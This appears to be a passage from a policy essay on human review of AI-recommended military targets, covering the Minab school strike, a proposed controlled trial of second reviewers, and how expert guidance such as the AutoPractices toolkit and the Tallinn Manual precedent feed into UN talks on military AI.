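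*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes how human analysts review the labels that Maven's AI puts on images, and how a user selects the target and orders the strike. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing the quality of judgment. The exercises are good evidence of speed, but CSIS does not report how many wrong targets either cell let through.

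The published figures also don't show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran, because many officers may have worked at once on lists that others had prepared before the war. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) called the exact use of Maven unclear.

Early reports said that Israeli operators in Gaza judged targets from a system called Lavender in seconds. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, cites media investigations which found that Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets. Both accounts could be true, because an officer can spend several minutes on a target without consulting another source.

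In the American strike that has drawn most of the attention, at least two missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The Pentagon opened an investigation but had not published its findings by 23 October.

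Accounts of what happened inside the targeting process are less certain, because they come mainly from unnamed officials. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that Maven included it among the recommended targets, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

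Other sources play down AI's role. Klare notes that officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they blamed on people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports a similar view and explains that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. Crootof (2026) groups the strike with American attacks in Afghanistan on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified people in 2021 as preventable tragedies.

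These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because people failed to update the record and others may then have trusted software that repeated it. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, cites the Bloomberg report as saying that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and it didn't. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline goes beyond the evidence, since the Pentagon has published no such conclusion. If the detail about Maven is right, though, the staff made an error of omission, which the West Point experiment was not designed to measure.

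Palantir reportedly replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. If so, staff who thought Maven was checking the files misunderstood what it did. A general course on AI might not have corrected them, because they needed to know which checks people had to do themselves when using Maven.

A second reviewer might have helped if he had checked sources other than the military record. The school had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times, so a civilian-harm specialist who searched for the address could have found the school. Another officer reading the same military record would probably have agreed with the first.

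Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision to strike. If so, having a person make the decision did not protect the school.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Automatically comparing old and new satellite images could well catch a case like Minab. It could also make reviewers less careful about what the check doesn't cover, so somebody should measure how many errors get past both the software and the reviewers.

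Like the air defence disasters, the Minab strike can't show how often human review fails. To judge the reviewers, outsiders would need to know how many wrong targets they stopped and how many other strikes hit the wrong place, and the Pentagon has published neither figure.

### Why field results are scarce, and a trial that would help

Field results are scarce partly because armed forces keep them secret. A defence ministry may know how many wrong targets its operators fail to catch and have good reason to keep that from an enemy. The lack of public results therefore doesn't show that a practice fails, but outside experts can't cite trials they haven't seen as evidence that it works.

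Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because some forces don't seem to collect the information. In *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), The Independent describes American air strikes in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Weeks later, a senior official boasted that AI had helped to identify the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether the strikes had involved AI. If it can't tell which strikes involved AI, it can't compare them with the others.

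Armed forces can also publish results when they want to, as the West Point experiment and the Maven exercises show. A useful next trial would be about second reviewers, whom the AutoPractices toolkit recommends and about whom the simulator studies give reason for doubt. A second reviewer costs staff time, so the fair comparison is with one operator who gets all of that time herself. It could work like this:

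1. The ministry recruits 240 serving operators who review targets. It assigns 80 at random to work alone, with 60 seconds for each recommendation. The other 160 form 80 pairs. Each member of a pair gets 30 seconds, in a separate room, without learning the other's answer, and a target passes only if both approve it.
2. Each single operator and each pair reviews the same 100 recommendations at the end of a normal shift. Only five are wrong, because people who meet frequent errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work.
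3. In three of the five, the software has mistaken a peaceful gathering for a command post. In the other two, the military record is out of date, the software raises no alarm, and a recent satellite image that would reveal the problem is one click away.
4. The researchers count how many wrong targets pass and how many real command posts people reject.
5. Before the trial starts, the ministry writes down which results would lead it to require a second reviewer.

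Each arm would produce 400 decisions about wrong targets. If single operators approved the target in 80 of them and pairs in 40, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for some operators being more careless than others. If pairs approved 76, the ministry would have little reason to pay for a second operator.

The second count matters as well, because either member of a pair can block a target. If each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of real command posts, and their mistakes are independent, the pair will block 19 per cent of them. A commander might accept that error rate for a target list compiled over weeks but not for missiles about to launch.

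The researchers should also find out why errors got through. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, sets out a NATO research team's six dimensions of human control. These overlap with the AutoPractices definition of human agency, but the team treats each one as a matter of degree. Asking operators a few questions about these dimensions after the session, and logging who opened the satellite image, would help to distinguish those who never looked at it from those who looked and misjudged it.

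The participants would know that nobody could die, and some might be more or less careful in a war. Still, the trial would test serving operators on their own kind of work, which the students and cadets were not doing. The ministry could publish the percentages without releasing its rules for combat, the footage or the software.

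## How expert guidance reaches international talks

Suppose a ministry ran that trial and found that pairs of operators let through half as many wrong targets. Somebody would still have to bring the result to the diplomats who negotiate about military AI. Outside experts have no vote in these talks, so their advice counts only if a government takes it up. They have five main ways of reaching governments:

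- They can send a written submission when the UN Secretary-General prepares a report. UNIDIR did this with its road map for future policy, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications*, by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues.
- The organisers of a meeting can invite them to open a session, before governments take the floor.
- They can hold side events. Dorsey and her colleagues prepared one for the June 2026 talks in Geneva, and UNIDIR held a two-day conference straight after them.
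- They can advise one delegation or ministry privately. This may be the most effective way, because an official can turn a suggestion into a government proposal. It is also the hardest to trace, since neither side usually publishes the advice.
- They can sit in several projects at once. According to the biographical note in Sweijs and Romansky (2024), *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Tim Sweijs directs research at HCSS, advised the Global Commission's secretariat, holds a fellowship at the Netherlands Defence Academy and has testified before the UN Security Council.

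### How the UN collected outside views

The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, first took up military AI in 2024. Until then, groups of states had discussed it outside the UN, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two REAIM summits, proposed a resolution. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed it by 159 votes to two, with five abstentions, according to HCSS. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239.

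The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. It also acknowledges the contribution of academics, campaigners and companies, and underlines "the importance of a multi-stakeholder approach". But it treats their views differently from those of states. In paragraph 7, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and write a report "summarizing those views". In paragraph 8, it asked him to invite views from other organisations, scientists and industry, and to include them in an annex.

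UNODA asked for contributions on 12 February 2025 and reproduced those that arrived by 11 April in document A/80/78, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). Thirty-one member states, not including the United States, replied, as did the European Union and 18 other contributors. The summary, which covers only what states wrote, and the Secretary-General's own conclusions take up pages 4 to 14. The states' replies follow, and those of the 18 other contributors start on page 94.

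The entry for AutoNorms, Bode's earlier project, is on page 102, and a diplomat with an hour to prepare for a meeting will probably not read that far. If an outside expert wanted the summary to mention operators who have ten seconds per target, the best way was to persuade a government to write about them in its own reply. UNIDIR's briefing note for governments was therefore more likely to affect the summary than UNIDIR's own submission.

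The 18 outside contributions also represent fewer than 18 independent views. Bode's university appears a second time, in a joint submission with three other institutions, and a third submission came from the Global Commission, which she advised. Three of the 12 civil-society entries carry the name of Stop Killer Robots, and a fourth is from a member of that coalition, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2025), which fully endorses the coalition's submission.

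### A meeting open to everyone, with nothing to decide

In 2025 the same two governments proposed a follow-up. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegation told the First Committee that it had discussed the text bilaterally, in smaller groups, within a "cross regional core group" and in open consultations. An outside expert seeking to change the text would presumably have had to go through one of the governments involved.

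In *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, describes the negotiations over a UN resolution to hold meetings on military AI. Several delegations asked the sponsors what kind of meetings they wanted. Few liked a suggestion to hold webinars, and one delegation wanted to make sure that the meetings would have no official status. The sponsors settled on the word "exchanges", which was broad enough for most delegations. Others tried to persuade the major powers that three days of talks was a modest request. Russia and the United States still voted against the resolution, which passed in December by 167 votes to five.

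UNODA records that resolution 80/58 opened the exchanges to the "full participation" of academics, campaigners and industry as well as states. The only required product was a "written factual summary" for the First Committee. Nobody was going to adopt anything, which is probably why governments that scrutinise every word in the consensus-based expert group could let a professor or a Microsoft director speak here. In its agenda for the meeting, UNODA asked how future talks could include outsiders "while preserving State-led decision making".

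### Who spoke in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Apart from the opening, the session on next steps and the sessions without invited speakers, the agenda in UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists 18 speakers. At least six of them had worked on AutoPractices, advised the Global Commission, or both:

| Speaker | Subject of the session | Role elsewhere |
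|---|---|---|
| Ingvild Bode | Deployment and use | Led AutoPractices; advised the Global Commission |
| Zena Assaad | Sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning | Took part in AutoPractices; advised the Global Commission |
| Netta Goussac | Sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning | Took part in AutoPractices |
| Yasmin Afina | Current developments | Advised the Global Commission; works at UNIDIR |
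| Giacomo Persi Paoli | Proposals for norms | Advised the Global Commission; works at UNIDIR |
| Vincent Boulanin | AI and other technologies | Advised the Global Commission; works at SIPRI |

The two projects accounted for six of the 18 speakers, which is a large share, though the field is small and all six are obvious people to invite. The other 12 included a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, a vice dean from Tsinghua University in Beijing, a Kenyan defence official and an engineer from the drone maker ideaForge. The panels therefore drew widely from outside the two projects, although three of the five speakers on Tuesday morning had worked on AutoPractices.

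### Bode's two pathways

The organisers gave Bode the session on deployment and use, where she defined human agency as "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes". This is shorter than the toolkit's definition and doesn't explicitly require understanding. An operator who doesn't know that the software mistakes prayer meetings for command posts can still act and affect the outcome by approving the strike. That lack of understanding would count as a failure under the toolkit's definition, but under Bode's only if listeners read a good deal into "intentional".

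She then offered two "implementation pathways" and credited both to the toolkit. The first connects the people who use a system with those who worked on it earlier, through mechanisms for feedback, communication and contestation. For example, the operator could report that the software keeps flagging evening gatherings, and an engineer could tell her that the training footage came from another war. The first pathway also includes the toolkit's advice on cross-checking.

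In Bode's description, contestation mostly means that users find grounds to doubt the machine. She didn't say who must respond to a challenge, or whether an attack must wait for a response.

The second pathway is consistent documentation, which shares knowledge, communicates concerns and risks, and shows how teams use a system. Bode argued that both pathways must continue throughout the lifecycle.

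These were sensible items to pick from the 54. They need no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, they apply to decision-support software, and a small ministry could start on them without much money. They also require little political commitment, since a delegation could welcome feedback and record-keeping without accepting any limit on what its forces may attack or how fast.

She also interpreted the expert group's draft on autonomous weapons in the toolkit's terms. To her, its measures on human judgment and control appear designed to prevent nominal control, though she acknowledged that this is not explicit in the text. An expert can influence a text this way after governments have written it if officials adopt the expert's interpretation, but there is no sign yet that any officials have adopted hers.

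### An absent superpower and a "structured dialogue"

The United States did not attend the UN talks. According to Vestner and Cleobury (2026, *AI in the Military Domain*), this was consistent with the American argument that deciding the future of AI at the UN violates national sovereignty. Russia attended and submitted a working paper. Its representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures" (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*) but did not reject further dialogue. Russia wanted that dialogue to run by consensus and involve all the big powers, and it called the REAIM process, to which it was not invited, "destructive".

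Russia proposed holding these talks in the UN Disarmament Commission. Vestner and Cleobury suspect that the proposal was partly meant to obstruct them. The Commission works by consensus, and American opposition to an agenda item on emerging technologies had already prevented it from meeting formally that year.

Most states wanted a new process under the General Assembly that every state could join, and many favoured an open-ended working group, the UN's usual format for this. China also supported a new process. Participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary pledges. They agreed on none of these measures, but largely agreed that it would be useful to keep talking.

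The sponsors then faced a timing problem. The First Committee meets in October, but many states wanted to know the outcome of a November conference, which would decide the future of the talks on autonomous weapons, before committing to another process.

On 30 October, 171 states in the First Committee supported the third resolution on military AI. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). That sounds looser than a working group, perhaps because states are waiting for November, but it goes further than a single meeting. That autumn, 163 states also supported a separate resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

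UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security during the June exchanges. In October it announced a forum on military AI for people from every relevant sector, and "practical, voluntary guidelines" for industry. The institute's director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had funded the centre (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). The American government had thus helped to pay for a UN centre of experts on military AI while refusing to attend a UN meeting on the subject. This suggests that an expert body may be able to keep in contact with a government that has withdrawn from diplomatic talks, as long as the body's guidance is voluntary.

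Some guidance also came from the exchanges themselves. Irma Arguello, who runs an Argentine foundation, spoke on capacity-building and turned her remarks into a policy brief, *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* (2026). It includes five questions for governments to ask before they sign a contract for military AI. She thinks most states will buy or license such systems rather than build them, and will risk depending on the supplier.

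### Looking for the toolkit in state papers

All this shows that the experts had access: they could submit papers, open sessions and meet officials. Influence would mean that a government wrote or did something it would not have written or done without them. One way to look for it is to search official texts for the toolkit's language, and several phrases do seem to match:

| Phrase | Official text | Link to the toolkit |
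|---|---|---|
| "life cycle" | Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | Thirteen months older than the toolkit, and engineers used the idea long before |
| "human judgment and control" | Resolution 79/239 | The expert group in Geneva was already using similar wording |
| "nominal human input" | Expert group's draft, July 2024 | Also older, and gone from the definition by December 2025 |
| "automation bias" | Secretary-General's report, June 2025 | A psychologists' term |
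| "policy toolkits" | Agenda of the June 2026 exchanges | Late enough, but refers to toolkits in general |

The finished toolkit came out too late to be the source of the first four. Bode's earlier work or the 2024 IEEE framework could have been, but the details fit neither very well. The Secretary-General's summary attributes automation bias to "insufficiently trained human operators". Bode puts more weight on time pressure and on how people and software interact, so a government that had followed her argument would not have blamed training alone.

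The life-cycle language also differs. Resolution 79/239 lists stages from pre-design to decommissioning, but it puts procurement after use and includes no stage for training or for the political decision to deploy. The IEEE framework, and so the toolkit, puts procurement well before use. UNODA followed the resolution's order in June, so delegates discussed the military use of AI before its procurement. The phrase "human agency" appears in neither the resolution nor the agenda.

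No government seems to have cited the toolkit in a UN paper, but it would be early for that, since the AutoPractices team had published it only five months before the exchanges. Even if the UN's factual summary of the exchanges records Bode's recommendations, that would confirm only that she made them. Better evidence of the toolkit's influence would be a national paper, written after January 2026, that uses something as distinctive as the three-part definition of agency, or an official who says where a clause came from.

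In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas defined an "epistemic community" as a network of recognised professionals who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Qi and Kamnerdrat (2025) have studied expert communities in military AI governance. The people around AutoPractices and the Global Commission would only partly meet Haas's definition. They broadly agree that people should stay in charge and that early decisions matter. They agree less about evidence, because an engineer may want a test result where a lawyer wants a rule, and there are few experiments on the practices they recommend. Their policy goals also differ, as they range from campaigners for a ban to former Pentagon officials.

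In his best-known case, Haas studied how countries around the Mediterranean agreed to reduce pollution in the 1970s and 1980s. He found that governments did most where marine scientists and their allies had gained posts in the national administration. If military AI is similar, expert influence would show up first inside national administrations, and an AutoPractices participant who takes a job in a procurement office may matter more than many speeches in Geneva. Her influence would also be harder to notice, because she would probably change a contract template without citing anyone.

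### What happened to the Tallinn Manual

The *Tallinn Manual* is an earlier example of unofficial expert guidance on a military technology, and enough time has passed to see what governments did with it. After cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn invited about twenty lawyers and technical experts, led by the American lawyer Michael Schmitt, to work out how existing international law applies to cyber warfare. They published the manual in 2013, with 95 rules and a commentary on each. A second edition in 2017 added the law that applies in peacetime, bringing the total to 154 rules.

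The experts acted in a personal capacity, like the 49 in AutoPractices, but followed a stricter procedure. They had to agree unanimously on the wording of each rule, and the commentary records where they disagreed on how to interpret it. A government lawyer can therefore see which points the experts disputed, which a reader of the AutoPractices toolkit mostly can't.

Critics complained that nearly all the experts who wrote the first edition came from Western countries. For the second, Schmitt's team included experts from countries such as China and Thailand. The Dutch foreign ministry, which later created the Global Commission, organised meetings at which more than fifty states and international organisations commented on the drafts. Because these comments were unofficial and the experts kept control of the text, governments could point out mistakes without having to endorse the result.

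In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined whether the governments involved in 11 cyber operations after the first edition came out behaved as if the rules applied. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules. Governments often preferred silence or ambiguity, and a victim might condemn an attack without saying which rule the attacker had broken. Some states showed little interest in making the law more certain. But Efrony and Shany thought a growing need to respond to attacks together might make governments more favourable to the rules.

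The manual influenced what governments wrote more than how they reacted to attacks. When states began to publish their views on international law in cyberspace, several used it as a reference. Germany cited it repeatedly in its 2021 paper. In 2019 France cited it to disagree with its definition of an attack, which was based largely on physical effects. France also counted an operation that stops a system from providing its service. In 2018 the British attorney general said he could not derive a specific rule against cyber operations from the principle of sovereignty, although the manual's second edition contains one.

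I count the French objection as a sign of influence, because a government has little reason to respond in writing to a book it can ignore. The objection came six years after the book's first edition. If the toolkit followed the same timetable, a comparable response would come in about 2032.

Governments may never take positions on best-practice toolkits as they have on the Tallinn Manual, because the two kinds of document do different jobs. The manual was meant to restate law that already binds states. A government that suffers a cyberattack needs a legal position whether or not it likes the manual, and its lawyers will naturally look at the most detailed text available. But a ministry can carry on without a position on whether designers should avoid nudging operators towards "approve".

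The manual's rules can also gain legal force in a way that the toolkit's practices cannot. If enough governments accept a rule as a correct statement of the law and act accordingly, that supports the case that it binds everyone as custom. If fifty armies adopted a second reviewer because it works, they would share a habit but have no legal duty to keep it. In Bode's theory, such habits matter differently, because they could change what armies regard as normal. Outsiders would find that change harder to confirm than a footnote in a German position paper.

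The comparison works better for the parts of the toolkit that overlap with law, such as reviewing a weapon before use and taking precautions in attack. A government may have to explain to a court or an inquiry why its operators had ten seconds per target. Opposing lawyers could cite the toolkit as evidence of what careful experts considered feasible in 2026, even though its authors insist that it creates no obligations.

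### Does voluntary guidance delay a treaty?

Campaigners fear that voluntary guidance will replace or delay a treaty. A government can cite its training courses and audits as evidence that it takes human control seriously, and argue that new law is unnecessary. Meanwhile, its army gets used to the AI systems, and a ban becomes harder to achieve every year.

Russia's position in June gives this fear some support. Russia rejected binding measures but, according to Vestner and Cleobury, thought the Disarmament Commission could agree on "practical guiding principles". At the November conference, the United States also preferred voluntary norms to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Both governments therefore treat a non-binding text as an alternative to law, not a first step towards it. Even that alternative isn't secure, since Vestner and Cleobury report that the United States has suspended work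 on its own voluntary declaration.

The AutoPractices team calls its approach complementary to what states are doing, and Bode has called for binding rules herself. The team can argue that if a treaty requires human control, staff will need something like the toolkit to know how to comply. It can also argue that people already use these systems and need guidance before the expert group finishes an instrument, which may happen in 2028. The toolkit cannot have caused the resistance of Russia and the United States, because both opposed a ban at the 2021 conference, before AutoPractices existed.

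Ong argues for practical cooperation from a defence ministry's point of view. The UN's disarmament tradition is to restrict and regulate, which she calls "an unpalatable proposition" for armed forces that want to adopt AI quickly. She suggests that like-minded ministries could start small at defence conferences, in areas such as testing. Her example is the protection of undersea infrastructure, where countries went from first conversations to an initiative on guiding principles in about a year. That was quick, but protecting one's own cables is easy to agree on, and none of those countries had to give up a weapon.

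Whether guidance and law compete depends partly on the system. For most software that only recommends targets, there is no treaty text for a toolkit to displace. In June 2026, however, the London campaign group Privacy International asked states for a moratorium on AI systems for the use of force, including decision support, until international rules and effective safeguards are in place. Its paper, *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military*, also calls on companies to stop supplying these systems in the meantime.

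A ministry can't follow both the moratorium and the toolkit for the same software. The moratorium would require it to switch off the system that labels buildings as command posts, while the toolkit would have it keep the system running and improve the screen, the training and the records. The toolkit is fairly well described as "complementary" to a future treaty on autonomous weapons, but not to a demand to stop using the system. Successful improvements would make civilians safer than they were with the original software, though perhaps not safer than without it. If the improvements fail, the ministry will still have a respectable reason to keep using a system it should have switched off.

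Voluntary measures were followed by a treaty in one earlier case but not in another. National moratoriums on exporting landmines, beginning with an American one in 1992, came before the 1997 landmine treaty and probably helped to prepare it, although the United States never joined. In 2015 a UN expert group on cybersecurity agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behavior. More than a decade later, states are still discussing how to implement them, and there is no treaty on the subject. Neither case shows what effect the voluntary measures had. Governments may, for example, have chosen norms for cyberspace because a treaty was already unachievable.

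So far, the clearest delay in the talks on military AI has been to the broader process, which states hesitated to set up because they were waiting to see what would happen to the one on autonomous weapons. The processes also compete for staff. Vestner and Cleobury warn of "process fatigue", since even large foreign ministries find it hard to staff all the UN's working groups. If a small mission has two disarmament diplomats and sends one to a dialogue on good practice, it has only one left for the treaty talks.

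Better evidence should become available by 2028, when the expert group is due to finish. Researchers could take the 98 states that supported a binding instrument in November or were open to negotiating one, and record which of them adopt detailed national guidance on human control. If 20 did, researchers could match each with a similar state that didn't. The campaigners' fear would look justified if, for example, eight of the 20 had dropped their support for binding rules by 2028, compared with two of the others, and exaggerated if support had held equally well in both groups.

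The order of events would matter, because a government that has already lost interest in a treaty may adopt guidance as a consolation. Researchers would need to read delegations' explanations of their votes and interview the officials who wrote their instructions. If a delegate said that national guidance makes a treaty unnecessary, that would be direct evidence for the campaigners' view, although it could still be an excuse. If a delegation proposed adding to the treaty a testing or documentation requirement that its own army already follows, and told the others that it works and that they can afford it, that would support the experts who wrote the toolkit.
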